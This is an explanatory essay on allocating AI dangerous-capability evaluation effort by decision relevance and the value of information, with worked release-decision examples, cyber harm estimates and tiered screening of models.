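# Decision relevance and value of information in allocating AI evaluation effort

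## Evaluations, thresholds and the decisions that follow

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as guiding an amateur in making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human direction. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models, and outside organisations and government institutes run more. Evaluators group the tests by the kind of harm at issue, or risk domain (such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation). Each test takes money and scarce expert time, and sometimes delays a product, so someone has to decide which ones to run. One answer is to favour the tests whose results are most likely to change a decision about releasing, protecting or regulating a model.

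### What an evaluation looks like

In the summer of 2025 a research organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. For eight weeks both groups attempted basic molecular biology laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. The models showed signs of helping with individual steps but made no significant difference to how often people completed all three core tasks. According to an account by one of the trial's organisers, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), this result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

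The Active Site trial was an uplift trial, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Uplift trials are the most convincing form of evaluation and the slowest. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running.

Benchmarks, which are automated question sets, are at the other end. A program quickly puts multiple-choice or open-ended questions to the model and grades the answers. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. METR gives figures for two well-known biology benchmarks. One cost an estimated $0.4 million, which is within SecureBio's range, but the other cost $2.9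 million, more than the Active Site trial. Evaluators can save money by running a benchmark again on the next model, but most biology benchmarks now become too easy for models within months, which reduces the saving.

In an agent task, the model has to use tools in a simulated environment over many steps. The cost of these tasks varies greatly with their realism. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code segments where testers have planted flaws, and is cheap to set up and run. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions security experts work in, and requires evaluators to run several systems together. CyberGym covers many more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most.

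Harder versions cost even more. The head of one testing company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying them on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Computing is another expense. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what the newest models can do, because the longest and hardest tasks are cut off first. Building such tests also takes time. When Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, invited proposals in early 2025 for harder agent benchmarks and related research, it expected typical grants to last six months to two years and total $200,000 to $5 million.

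Expert probing is the least standardised form of evaluation. Specialists question a model over many turns to see whether it has rare and dangerous knowledge, or they attack it as an adversary would, which is called red-teaming. Most of the cost is the specialists' time, and an exercise can be any length that access to the model allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists red teams' ability to adapt to the model they are testing as an advantage. It also notes that results depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds they get, and that a team's failure to find a danger is weak evidence that there is none.

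### Thresholds and what companies attach to them

A test score is little help to a company deciding what to do until someone has decided which scores matter. Developers set this out in a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's capabilities to the protections it needs and to decisions about its release. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

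Capability thresholds are central to a safety framework. Each is a level of ability at which the developer or a regulator has said that stronger protection is needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

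A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Anthropic lists these safeguards for its chemical and biological threshold: classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

An if-then commitment links a threshold to a decision by stating what the developer will do if a model crosses it. These commitments differ between companies, even when they use the same terms. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, a model that OpenAI rates "High" needs security controls and safeguards, while Meta's framework lists "do not release" for the same rating. NVIDIA scores models from one to five and sends those that score five to an independent committee. The same finding could therefore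 hold up a release at one company and lead to an extra filter at another, so a test's value depends on the action the developer has committed to as well as the threshold.

The commitments also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Where it could not tell whether a model had crossed one, it applied the safeguards anyway.

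Developers report test results in two kinds of document. A system card covers one model and is normally released with it. It describes how the company trained the model, what the tests found and what the model's limits are. A risk report covers a company's models together and weighs the dangers against the safeguards in place. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. This difference between the documents affects the choice of tests, because a trial that takes too long for a model's system card may still finish in time for the next risk report.

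### The decisions a result can feed

Test results can inform at least seven decisions. Developers usually make the first six and governments make the seventh, though a government may press for any of them.

- Whether to continue training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, after a security incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold, as the company explained in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
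- Whether to use the model internally, and with what freedom. A company's own staff and research systems often work with a model before any customer does. OpenAI, for instance, began to require monitoring of every use of Astra that involved tools.
- Whether to release it to some people, such as vetted researchers or a limited first group of customers.
- Whether to release it to everyone. Publishing the weights is the most drastic version, because nobody can recall them afterwards.
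- Whether to add safeguards. Several developers did so in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices to make weapons.
- Whether to withdraw a model, or to tighten the terms on which people use it. This option exists only while the developer still controls access.
- Whether to legislate. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from leading developers, drawing on the voluntary ones. Such laws respond to the general run of evidence more than to any single result.

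It is harder to establish how much these decisions depend on tests. Bengio and colleagues write that highly consequential release decisions by companies and governments "partially rely" on evaluations. Their survey suggests some reasons for the word "partially". Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in actual use, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. There are still few external checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks.

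### Choosing tests by the decisions they could change

Time is often the tightest limit. METR says the gap between the end of training and the planned release is days or a few weeks, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators also work with restricted access and information. Ben Cottier guessed in his 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. With these limits, no evaluator can test every risk domain in depth.

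Under the principle of decision relevance, evaluators prioritize tests by how likely the results are to change what someone does, weighted by how much the change matters. A test has no value for a decision if none of its possible results would change that decision. Decision theorists call this value the value of information and have a way to calculate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) takes a similar view, that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether their findings inform deployment decisions.

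One alternative is to rank tests by the size of the harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, leans towards this, proposing to rank evaluations of AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence by their "downstream societal significance rather than technical novelty alone". This is a sound correction to testing whatever is technically novel, but the size of a harm shows only how much depends on deciding well, not whether another test would improve the decision. Another is to rank tests by how much they reveal about a risk. Mougan and colleagues propose something like this for regulators under the EU's AI Act, who would weigh an evaluation's informational value against its burden on the developer. Tests that reveal more are usually also more useful for decisions, since a test that reveals nothing cannot improve one. But an informative test won't improve a decision if the decision-maker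 would do the same thing whatever the result.

Even when a risk is grave, further testing of whether a model poses it may be worth little if the safeguards will stay in place whatever the result. Anthropic, for example, has said that it will maintain or improve its present safeguards against the chemical and biological threshold described above. Suppose it finishes a new model, and an evaluator offers to spend another two million dollars finding out whether novices could use it to make a known biological weapon. That harm is about as grave as any in the framework, but the filters will stay on either way. The money might do more good in a test of whether determined users can get round the filters, because a bad result would give engineers something to fix. Or it might go to a test of Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons, since a model that crossed it would get protections over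 a wider set of uses.

The size of the harm still matters, because it determines how much changing a decision is worth. An evaluation with a small chance of changing a decision about pandemics can easily be worth more than one that is almost certain to change a decision about spam.

The example also depends on the prediction that the company would keep the safeguards after either result. Filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, and METR expects those refusals to matter more as models become more useful to scientists. A developer that wanted to loosen its filters would need evidence that the risk was low, and the two-million-dollar trial would then be relevant to its decision again.

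## How to calculate what a test result is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer tied it to the loss from choosing wrongly. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, and that the calculation must also include the consequences. The method needs only a few inputs, which can all be shown in one invented example.

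### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model that may be dangerous, meaning that it could give serious help to someone planning an attack. Before running any test, the developer assigns a prior probability p to the model being dangerous. The developer can release the model with heavy safeguards or without them. Each combination of an action and a state (dangerous or not) has a loss, which measures all the bad consequences in a common unit.

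Heavy safeguards cause a loss of 8 whether or not the model is dangerous, counting the engineering, the legitimate users whom the filters turn away and the sales that go to competitors. A dangerous model causes harm of 100 without the safeguards and 2 with them. A safe model causes no harm.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release with heavy safeguards | 10 | 8 |
| Release without them | 100 | 0 |

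The expected loss is 8 + 2p with heavy safeguards and 100p without them. The two are equal at a prior of p = 8/98, or about 8.2%, and the safeguards give the lower expected loss whenever the prior is above that. A developer can therefore think a model is very probably safe and still be right to use them, since a one-in-twelve chance of danger is enough to justify it.

### Perfect information

Say the developer's prior is 5%. With no test, it releases without heavy safeguards and expects a loss of 5. Now suppose it could learn the truth for certain. In the 5% of cases where the model is dangerous it would add the safeguards and lose 10, and in the other 95% it would lose nothing, for an expected loss of 0.5. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. This is the value of perfect information (VPI), and in general:

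VPI = minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ P(s) minₐ L(a, s)

L(a, s) is the loss from action a in state s, P(s) is the prior probability of that state, Σₛ sums over the states, and minₐ takes the smallest value over the actions. The developer must choose one action for all states in the first term, but can choose a different action for each state in the second.

No test can be worth more for this decision than perfect information, so the value of perfect information is a useful first check. If one unit is $10 million, perfect information is worth $45 million to this developer, and the developer can turn down any test that costs more, however accurate it is.

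### A test that makes mistakes

Real tests are fallible. Suppose one flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would flag 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones. It would clear the other 865, including 10 dangerous ones.

So a flagged model has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or 29.6%, and a cleared model has a chance of about 1.2%. These probabilities fall on opposite sides of 8.2%, so the developer should add the safeguards if the test flags the model and leave them off if it doesn't. Across the 1,000 models, it would lose 8 on each of the 135 flagged ones, 2 more on each of the 40 of those that are dangerous, and 100 on each of the 10 dangerous models that the test cleared. That comes to 2,160, or 2.16 per model. Without the test, the loss was 5 per model, so the test is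 worth 2.84 per model.

This is the value of sample information (VSI):

VSI = minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σₓ P(x) minₐ Σₛ P(s | x) L(a, s)

Here x is a possible test result, and P(s | x) is the probability of state s after seeing x, calculated with Bayes' rule.

All of the 2.84 comes from cases where the test flags the model, because after a clean result the developer does what it would have done anyway. The test flags the model 13.5% of the time, and switching to heavy safeguards in those cases cuts the expected loss from 29.6 to 8.6, a gain of 21. Multiplying 13.5% by 21 gives 2.84, which measures the test's decision relevance.

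### Why the value can be zero but not negative

If the developer's prior is instead 50%, it would add the safeguards without any test, since its expected loss is 9 with them and 50 without. If the test flags the model, the probability of danger rises to 89%. If the test clears it, the probability drops to 18%, a large change that still leaves it well above the 8.2% threshold for adding safeguards. The test isn't accurate enough to change the developer's decision, so it is worth nothing to the developer. Perfect information would still be worth 4, because in half of all cases it would save the cost of safeguards that the model did not need.

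A free result can't have a negative value, because the developer can always ignore it. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a short proof. A decision-maker who sees the result and sticks to the original plan has the same expected loss as before, and choosing again after each result can lower that loss but never raise it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, notes that the gain is zero only if every possible result leads to the same action, or if the decision-maker was already certain what the result would be. Philosophers usually credit the theorem to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

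The guarantee has conditions, most of which Skyrms sets out. Testing must not alter the thing under test. Skyrms gives the example of lighting a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. The decision-maker must also update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. The guarantee covers only one decision-maker, since a result can leave a developer worse off if a regulator with different losses acts on it.

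Awkwardly, a test for a danger that nobody can respond to also gets a value of zero, however grave the danger.

### The range of priors in which a test is worth running

The test was worth 2.84 at a prior of 5% and nothing at 50%, so somewhere in between it stops being useful. To find the limits, take a developer who will follow the test whatever the result. It adds safeguards to the 0.8p of cases that are dangerous and flagged and to the 0.1(1 − p) that are safe and flagged. It suffers harm of 2 in the first group, and harm of 100 in the 0.2p of cases that are dangerous and cleared. Its expected loss is:

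8 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 2 × 0.8p + 100 × 0.2p = 0.8 + 27.2p

Following the test is better than never adding safeguards if the prior, p, is above 1.1% (0.8 + 27.2p < 100p, so p > 0.8/72.8). It is better than always adding them if the prior is below 28.6% (0.8 + 27.2p < 8 + 2p, so p < 7.2/25.2). Outside that range, the developer should skip the test and act on its prior.

| Prior | Best action without a test | Expected loss | Value of perfect information | Value of this test |
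|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No heavy safeguards | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | No heavy safeguards | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.84 |
| 8.2% | Either | 8.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 20% | Heavy safeguards | 8.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | Heavy safeguards | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived the same rule for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. For any test and treatment, they calculated two threshold probabilities of disease. The test is worth doing only if the patient's probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing.

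Working in odds is a quicker way to find the limits, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies this method to tuberculosis. The developer's break-even point of 8.2% is odds of 8 to 90. A flag is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by eight. It can raise them to break-even only if the prior odds are at least 1 to 90, or 1.1%. A clean result multiplies the odds by 2/9 (20% against 90%), so it can lower them to break-even only if the prior odds are at most 36 to 90, or 28.6%. Anyone who knows a test's two error rates and the break-even point can do this calculation by hand.

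Any resources the test uses narrow the range of priors for which it is worth running. If those resources are worth 1 unit, the range is about 2.5% to 24.6%.

Greater potential harm can make a test less useful, because adding safeguards can become the right choice even after a clean result. If the harm is ten times larger, a dangerous model causes harm of 1,000 without safeguards and 20 with them. The break-even prior then falls to 0.8%, and the test is useful only for priors between about 0.1% and 3.6%. The developer with a prior of 5%, for whom the test was worth 2.84, should now add the safeguards without running it.

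The limits also depend on treating the test as a fixed pass or fail, but many tests give a score, and the evaluator picks the cut-off. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this choice leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on the prior. In the release example, suppose a stricter pass mark would catch 98% of dangerous models but clear only half of the safe ones. At a prior of 50%, the test was worth nothing with the original pass mark, but it is worth 1.1 with the stricter one, because a model that passes is now very likely safe.

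### Spending a limited budget

An evaluator choosing among several tests can start by subtracting each test's cost from its value. The cost includes losses from any delay and has to be in the same unit as the value. Any test with a positive remainder is worth running if there is money for it.

When the budget can't cover every test, the simplest case is one where the tests all cost the same and inform separate decisions. The evaluator runs the most valuable tests first until the budget is gone. *Should I stay or should I show* (2026) proves this rule for a related problem, deciding when to show a person supporting information. The best policy there is to show the information only when its value is above a cut-off, which rises as the budget shrinks.

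Choosing tests is harder when their costs differ. Suppose the budget is 3 units. One test is worth 5 and costs 3, for a net value of 2, the highest on the list. Two others cost 1 each and are worth 2.84 and 2.2. Their combined net value is 3.04, so the evaluator does better to run those two instead. Ranking by value per unit of cost gives the right answer here, but it isn't always reliable. *Search as Computation Allocation* points out that this rule needs extra assumptions, such as being able to buy part of an item. Half an uplift trial, for example, is rarely much use. With a short list, the evaluator can compare every set of tests that the budget allows.

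When tests bear on the same decision, their values can't simply be added. Suppose two tests have the same error rates as the test above and make their mistakes independently of each other. At a prior of 5%, each is worth 2.84 alone. The sum is 5.68, but even perfect information is worth only 4.5. Together the two tests are worth 2.88, so the second adds only 0.04.

A second such test adds almost no value because the first moves the probability of danger to near one end of the range in which the test could change the decision. If the first test flags the model, the probability rises to 29.6%, just above the range. If it clears the model, the probability falls to 1.16%, just inside the lower limit. A second test that always gave the same answer as the first would add nothing.

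At a prior of 50% the opposite happens. Each test alone is worth zero, so an evaluator who judged them one at a time would reject both. Together they are worth 1.44, because two clean results lower the probability of danger to 4.7%, which is low enough for the developer to leave off the safeguards.

*Choosing What to Observe* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must choose which parts of an image to inspect, has a similar example with hypothetical costs. Answering at once is worth 0.50. Taking the best single look first lowers the net value to 0.45, but a cheap look that shows where the answer is, followed by a second look there, raises it to 0.60. Similarly, most of the value of a cheap screening test in AI evaluation may come from helping the evaluator decide whether to run the expensive test that follows, so the evaluator needs to value the two tests together.

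### Where the losses and priors come from

The numbers so far are invented. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put figures on the harm side of the calculation for cyberattacks. For each of ten kinds of attack they multiply three things:

expected annual harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They use this to estimate how much harm a model would add to what attackers already do. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm from each success. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to another 5,000 attempts a year, of which 60% would succeed, adding $12 billion of harm a year. The 60% comes from an AISI evaluation in which the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six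 of ten attempts.

The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. Anterola and colleagues then scale this figure up or down for other forms of release.

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
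| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's safety law, SB-53. The law applies it to damage from a single incident, so they treat it as a rough reference point for an annual total. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface gives them.

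This fills in only part of a loss table. The estimates leave out what it costs to restrict a model, and they count nothing for the help that the same model gives to defenders. Still, they are enough to show which tests could change a verdict. If the model had never completed the simulated attack, the public-interface figure would have been about $49.9 billion, still far above $1 billion. So on these assumptions, no result from that evaluation could have made public release acceptable. (Anterola and colleagues do use it for something else. They propose that a model's first full completion should trigger stronger safeguards, and they don't rest that proposal on the dollar figures.)

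An audit of the vetting process could matter much more. The figure for vetted customers is based on the assumption that attackers keep about 0.5% of the exposure they would have with public access. If the true share were a little over three times that, the total would pass $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues reach a similar view when they grade each input by whether it could change a verdict on a threshold. They rate the access-control figures as highly important because those figures determine the release verdict. Assumptions about help to state-level attackers are rated unimportant, since they account for little of the harm.

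They give no such estimate for biological weapons. The number of attempted sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, so nobody has observed how often they succeed, and any casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can offer probabilities, but there is no record of attacks to check them against.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The formulas give exact answers from inexact inputs. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they set most of their parameters by judgement. They anchor their model to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated one success rate in two ways and got 60% and 8.4%. Errors this large can change whether a test is worth running. In the release example, a tenfold change in the harm was enough to make a worthwhile test worthless.

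Choosing between tests often doesn't require exact inputs. Suppose a developer's advisers disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and their probabilities run from 3% to 24%. If they accept the losses and error rates in the release example, they should all agree to buy the test for 1 unit without settling their disagreement, because the test is worth buying at that price for every probability in that range. Break-even points help in the same way, because it is easier to judge whether a probability is above or below 8% than to estimate it exactly.

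The same method applies to the cyber estimates. At the bottom of the confidence interval for cybercrime losses, the harm from a public interface is still $13.6 billion. If the figure for attacks on large companies is 8.4% instead of 60%, the harm is about $52 billion. Neither uncertainty changes the verdict on public release, so a study that resolved them would be worth little for that decision.

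The error from a wrong prior also has a mathematical limit. *NeuronSifter* (2026), which describes an AI system for choosing brain treatments, states that the value of a test shifts by at most 2L times the distance between the two sets of beliefs, where L is the largest possible loss. With two states, the distance is the difference between the two priors. This limit is less reassuring when L is large. In the release example L is 100, so the limit for a prior that is wrong by three percentage points is 6, which is more than the test is worth at any prior. The actual shift between priors of 5% and 8% is about 2.2.

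When the evidence is this thin, some people would rather not commit to a single probability. *Can free evidence be bad* argues that Good's theorem does not hold in general on the plausible theories of how to decide with imprecise probabilities, so these people have no guarantee that free evidence is worth having. Trying several precise priors in turn and checking whether the recommendation changes avoids this problem, because the theorem applies to each prior.

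If expert estimates of a biological risk ranged from 0.1% to 30%, the test in the release example could be worth anything from 0 to 5.1, and the calculation could not narrow that range. Comparing tests across risk domains is even harder, because it requires measuring losses from, for example, pandemics and ransomware in the same unit. The method is more reliable for ruling out tests that could not change a decision under any plausible inputs than for ranking the rest precisely.

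### How health economists use it

These methods are well established in health economics, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes, and the questions there are similar. A health service must decide whether to adopt a treatment on current evidence or pay for another trial first.

*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* (Heath, Hunink and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual steps. Researchers model each treatment's costs and benefits, work out the value of perfect information per patient, and multiply it by the number of patients the decision will affect. If the total is less than the cost of more research, they stop. Otherwise they look for the uncertainties that matter most to the choice of treatment, estimate the value of sample information for several possible trials, and pick the trial with the highest value after subtracting its cost and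 the harm to patients who wait longer for a better treatment.

One of their examples is a trial of when to turn breech babies before birth. The investigators used the standard method, which bases a trial's size on the risk of statistical error, and chose 730 patients per group. A later calculation based on the value of information gave 345. By that estimate, the smaller trial would have cut the budget from $2.8 million to $1.6 million and raised the expected net benefit from $179,000 to about $736,000. It would have been less likely to produce a statistically significant result, but a health service can reasonably choose the treatment that looks better even if the difference isn't significant.

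Making a study larger also tends to bring diminishing returns. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, an analysis of treatments for elderly stroke patients, perfect information was worth €8,959 per person. The value of a further trial rose from €1,697 to €7,549 as the trial got bigger, but each extra patient added less than the one before.

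Even in medicine, most organisations choose trials without this kind of calculation. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of trial networks and funders, found that more than two thirds relied on interpretive methods such as building consensus, and that only a small proportion used a quantitative approach. Heath and colleagues list some of the obstacles: the modelling takes time and specialist skills, earlier trial data can be hard to get, and funders often fix a study's design before anyone has worked out whether a different one would be worth more. AI evaluators have even less time, so they would need to build the loss table and work out the break-even points before they receive the model.

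## Choosing which models and domains to test in depth

An evaluator with a few days to test a new model can't calculate the value of every possible test. A cruder rule is to test in depth where the model's estimated ability is near a capability threshold and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true ability could be on either side.

### Distance from a threshold

Suppose an evaluator estimates a model's ability on some scale as m, with a standard deviation of s, and the threshold is at T. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is:

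p = Φ((m − T) / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. A model estimated to be three points below the threshold has about a 0.1% chance of having crossed it if the estimate's standard deviation is one point, and a 6.7% chance if it is two points. In the release example, the test was worth running for priors between 1.1% and 28.6%, so the developer should run it if the standard deviation is two points but not if it is one.

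Those limits correspond to estimates between about 2.3 and 0.6 standard deviations below the threshold. The whole range is below the threshold because the losses from an unprotected dangerous model are so much larger than those from using the safeguards. If the estimate is exactly at the threshold, there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed it, and the developer should already have the safeguards on. When the potential harm is severe, the models that most need deep testing are often those that look somewhat short of the threshold.

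Deep capability testing is worth little outside the range, where either the model is clearly below the threshold or the developer already treats it as having crossed. A developer can do this even while the evidence about the model's ability is unclear.

The same model can be in different positions in different domains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release largely because of its hacking skills, gives these judgements:

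| Threshold | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident, so Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway |
| Helping expert teams to make novel weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Automating AI research | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

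By the rule above, novel weapons and AI research deserved the deepest capability testing. Anthropic put a lot of effort into novel weapons. More than a dozen experts probed the model and graded how much it would help an attacker. Ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, compared the model's performance with that of 57 people in predicting how genetic sequences behave and designing new ones.

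Most of these results fell short of the marks Anthropic had set for the threshold. Anthropic would have taken the top grade from a third of the experts as a meaningful sign that the model might have crossed the threshold, but no expert gave that grade. In the biologists' trial, no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. On the sequence tasks, the model's average score passed the first mark, the 75th percentile of human scores, but not the second, the best person's score.

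### Screening first, then escalating

To apply the rule, an evaluator needs a rough estimate of a model's ability before paying for a more accurate one. A cheap screening test can provide the rough estimate. Mougan and colleagues describe how a regulator could organise this screening under EU law, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator to act proportionately, so any test it demands must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

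A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- A realistic test reflects the conditions an attacker would face, such as noisy inputs and incomplete information.
- A sensitive test registers meaningful changes in performance, which it can't do if it is far too easy or far too hard.
- A specific test measures abilities that the harm in question requires.
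- A rigorous test is valid and reliable as a measurement.

("Sensitive" and "specific" have different meanings in medical statistics, where they describe how often a test detects a condition in people who have it and rules it out in people who don't.) All four are matters of degree, and Mougan and colleagues leave the required level to case-by-case judgement, with advice from scientists.

A test is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes the money, computing and staff time to build and run the test, as well as intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or an interruption to its service. If a regulator plots the available tests by burden and information and removes every test that another one beats, the remaining tests form a Pareto frontier, along which more information always means more burden.

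Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. The regulator bases this choice on the latest estimate of the model's risk and its confidence in that estimate. If there is no estimate yet, the training data or the expected number of users can serve as an early indicator. The regulator also considers the developer's size and whether the developer caused its own constraints, for example by setting a tight launch date.

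The tiered process then runs as follows:

1. The evaluator starts with a cheap and unobtrusive test, such as multiple-choice questions.
2. If the model convincingly fails, the evaluator can stop, since a model that can't do a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one.
3. If the result is inconclusive, suggests a higher risk or is too close to a perfect score to be informative, the evaluator moves to a more realistic test, perhaps with tools and a longer running time.
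4. The evaluator continues in this way until reasonably confident in the estimate of the risk.

EU law also includes a precautionary principle. Mougan and colleagues take it to mean that reaching adequate confidence should carry considerable weight when balanced against the burden of further tests.

In their case study, an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval suits the screening stage. Because it points the model to the planted flaws, failure is informative but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench covers more stages of an attack and shows evaluators where the model gets stuck. CyberGym has more vulnerabilities, so its results are more statistically reliable. All three tests are on the frontier because each reaches a level of effectiveness that neither of the others can reach with as few resources. A regulator might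 require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

The case study is qualitative and includes no costs and no score that would trigger the next test. Mougan and colleagues list the minimum informational value of a test as an open research question and don't define how much confidence is enough. One possible stopping rule, based on the value of information, is to stop when the next test is worth less than it costs.

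Suppose a developer has 1,000 models with the release example's prior of 5%, and the full test costs 1 unit per model. The developer adds a screening test that costs 0.05 units, which 98% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones pass. Of the 571 models that fail the screen, only one is dangerous, or about 0.2%, so the full test isn't worth running on them. Of the 429 that pass, 49 are dangerous, or 11.4%, well within the range where the full test is useful.

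| Plan | Average loss from the release decision | Average cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Full test on every model | 2.16 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Screen, then full test on models that pass | 1.78 | 0.48 | 2.26 |

Screening cuts the cost of testing by about half. It also improves decisions, because the full test wrongly flags one in ten of the safe models it is given, and screening keeps most safe models from reaching it. These figures depend on the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent.

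With these numbers, stopping tests on a model that fails the screen is the right policy as long as the screen misses fewer than about 29% of dangerous models. An evaluator who doesn't know the miss rate can't be sure that stopping is safe.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Almost any model over the threshold would pass a rule-out test, so failing it is good evidence that a model hasn't crossed. Almost any model below the threshold would fail a rule-in test, so passing it is good evidence that a model has. The screen in the example is much better at ruling out than at ruling in, since failing it divides the odds of danger by 30, while passing it multiplies them by only about 2.5. The full test is better than the screen at ruling in, since a flag multiplies the odds by eight.

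Cheap tests tend to be rule-out tests because designers make them cheap by removing obstacles from the task. HonestCyberEval, for example, points the model to the flawed code. This help makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it also makes a success weaker evidence that the model could do the task unaided. To rule a threshold in, a test usually has to restore those obstacles, which accounts for much of its cost.

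Passing a rule-out test leaves open whether a model has crossed the threshold, though evaluators sometimes treat it as showing that the model has. That uncertainty can still be enough to justify a safeguard. In the example, passing the screen raises the probability of danger from 5% to 11.4%, above the break-even point of 8.2%, so a developer with no time for the full test should add the safeguards to every model that passes.

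In earlier system cards, Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. A model that failed these tasks lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up research. Recent models pass them all, so Anthropic no longer counts the results as evidence that a model is below the threshold.

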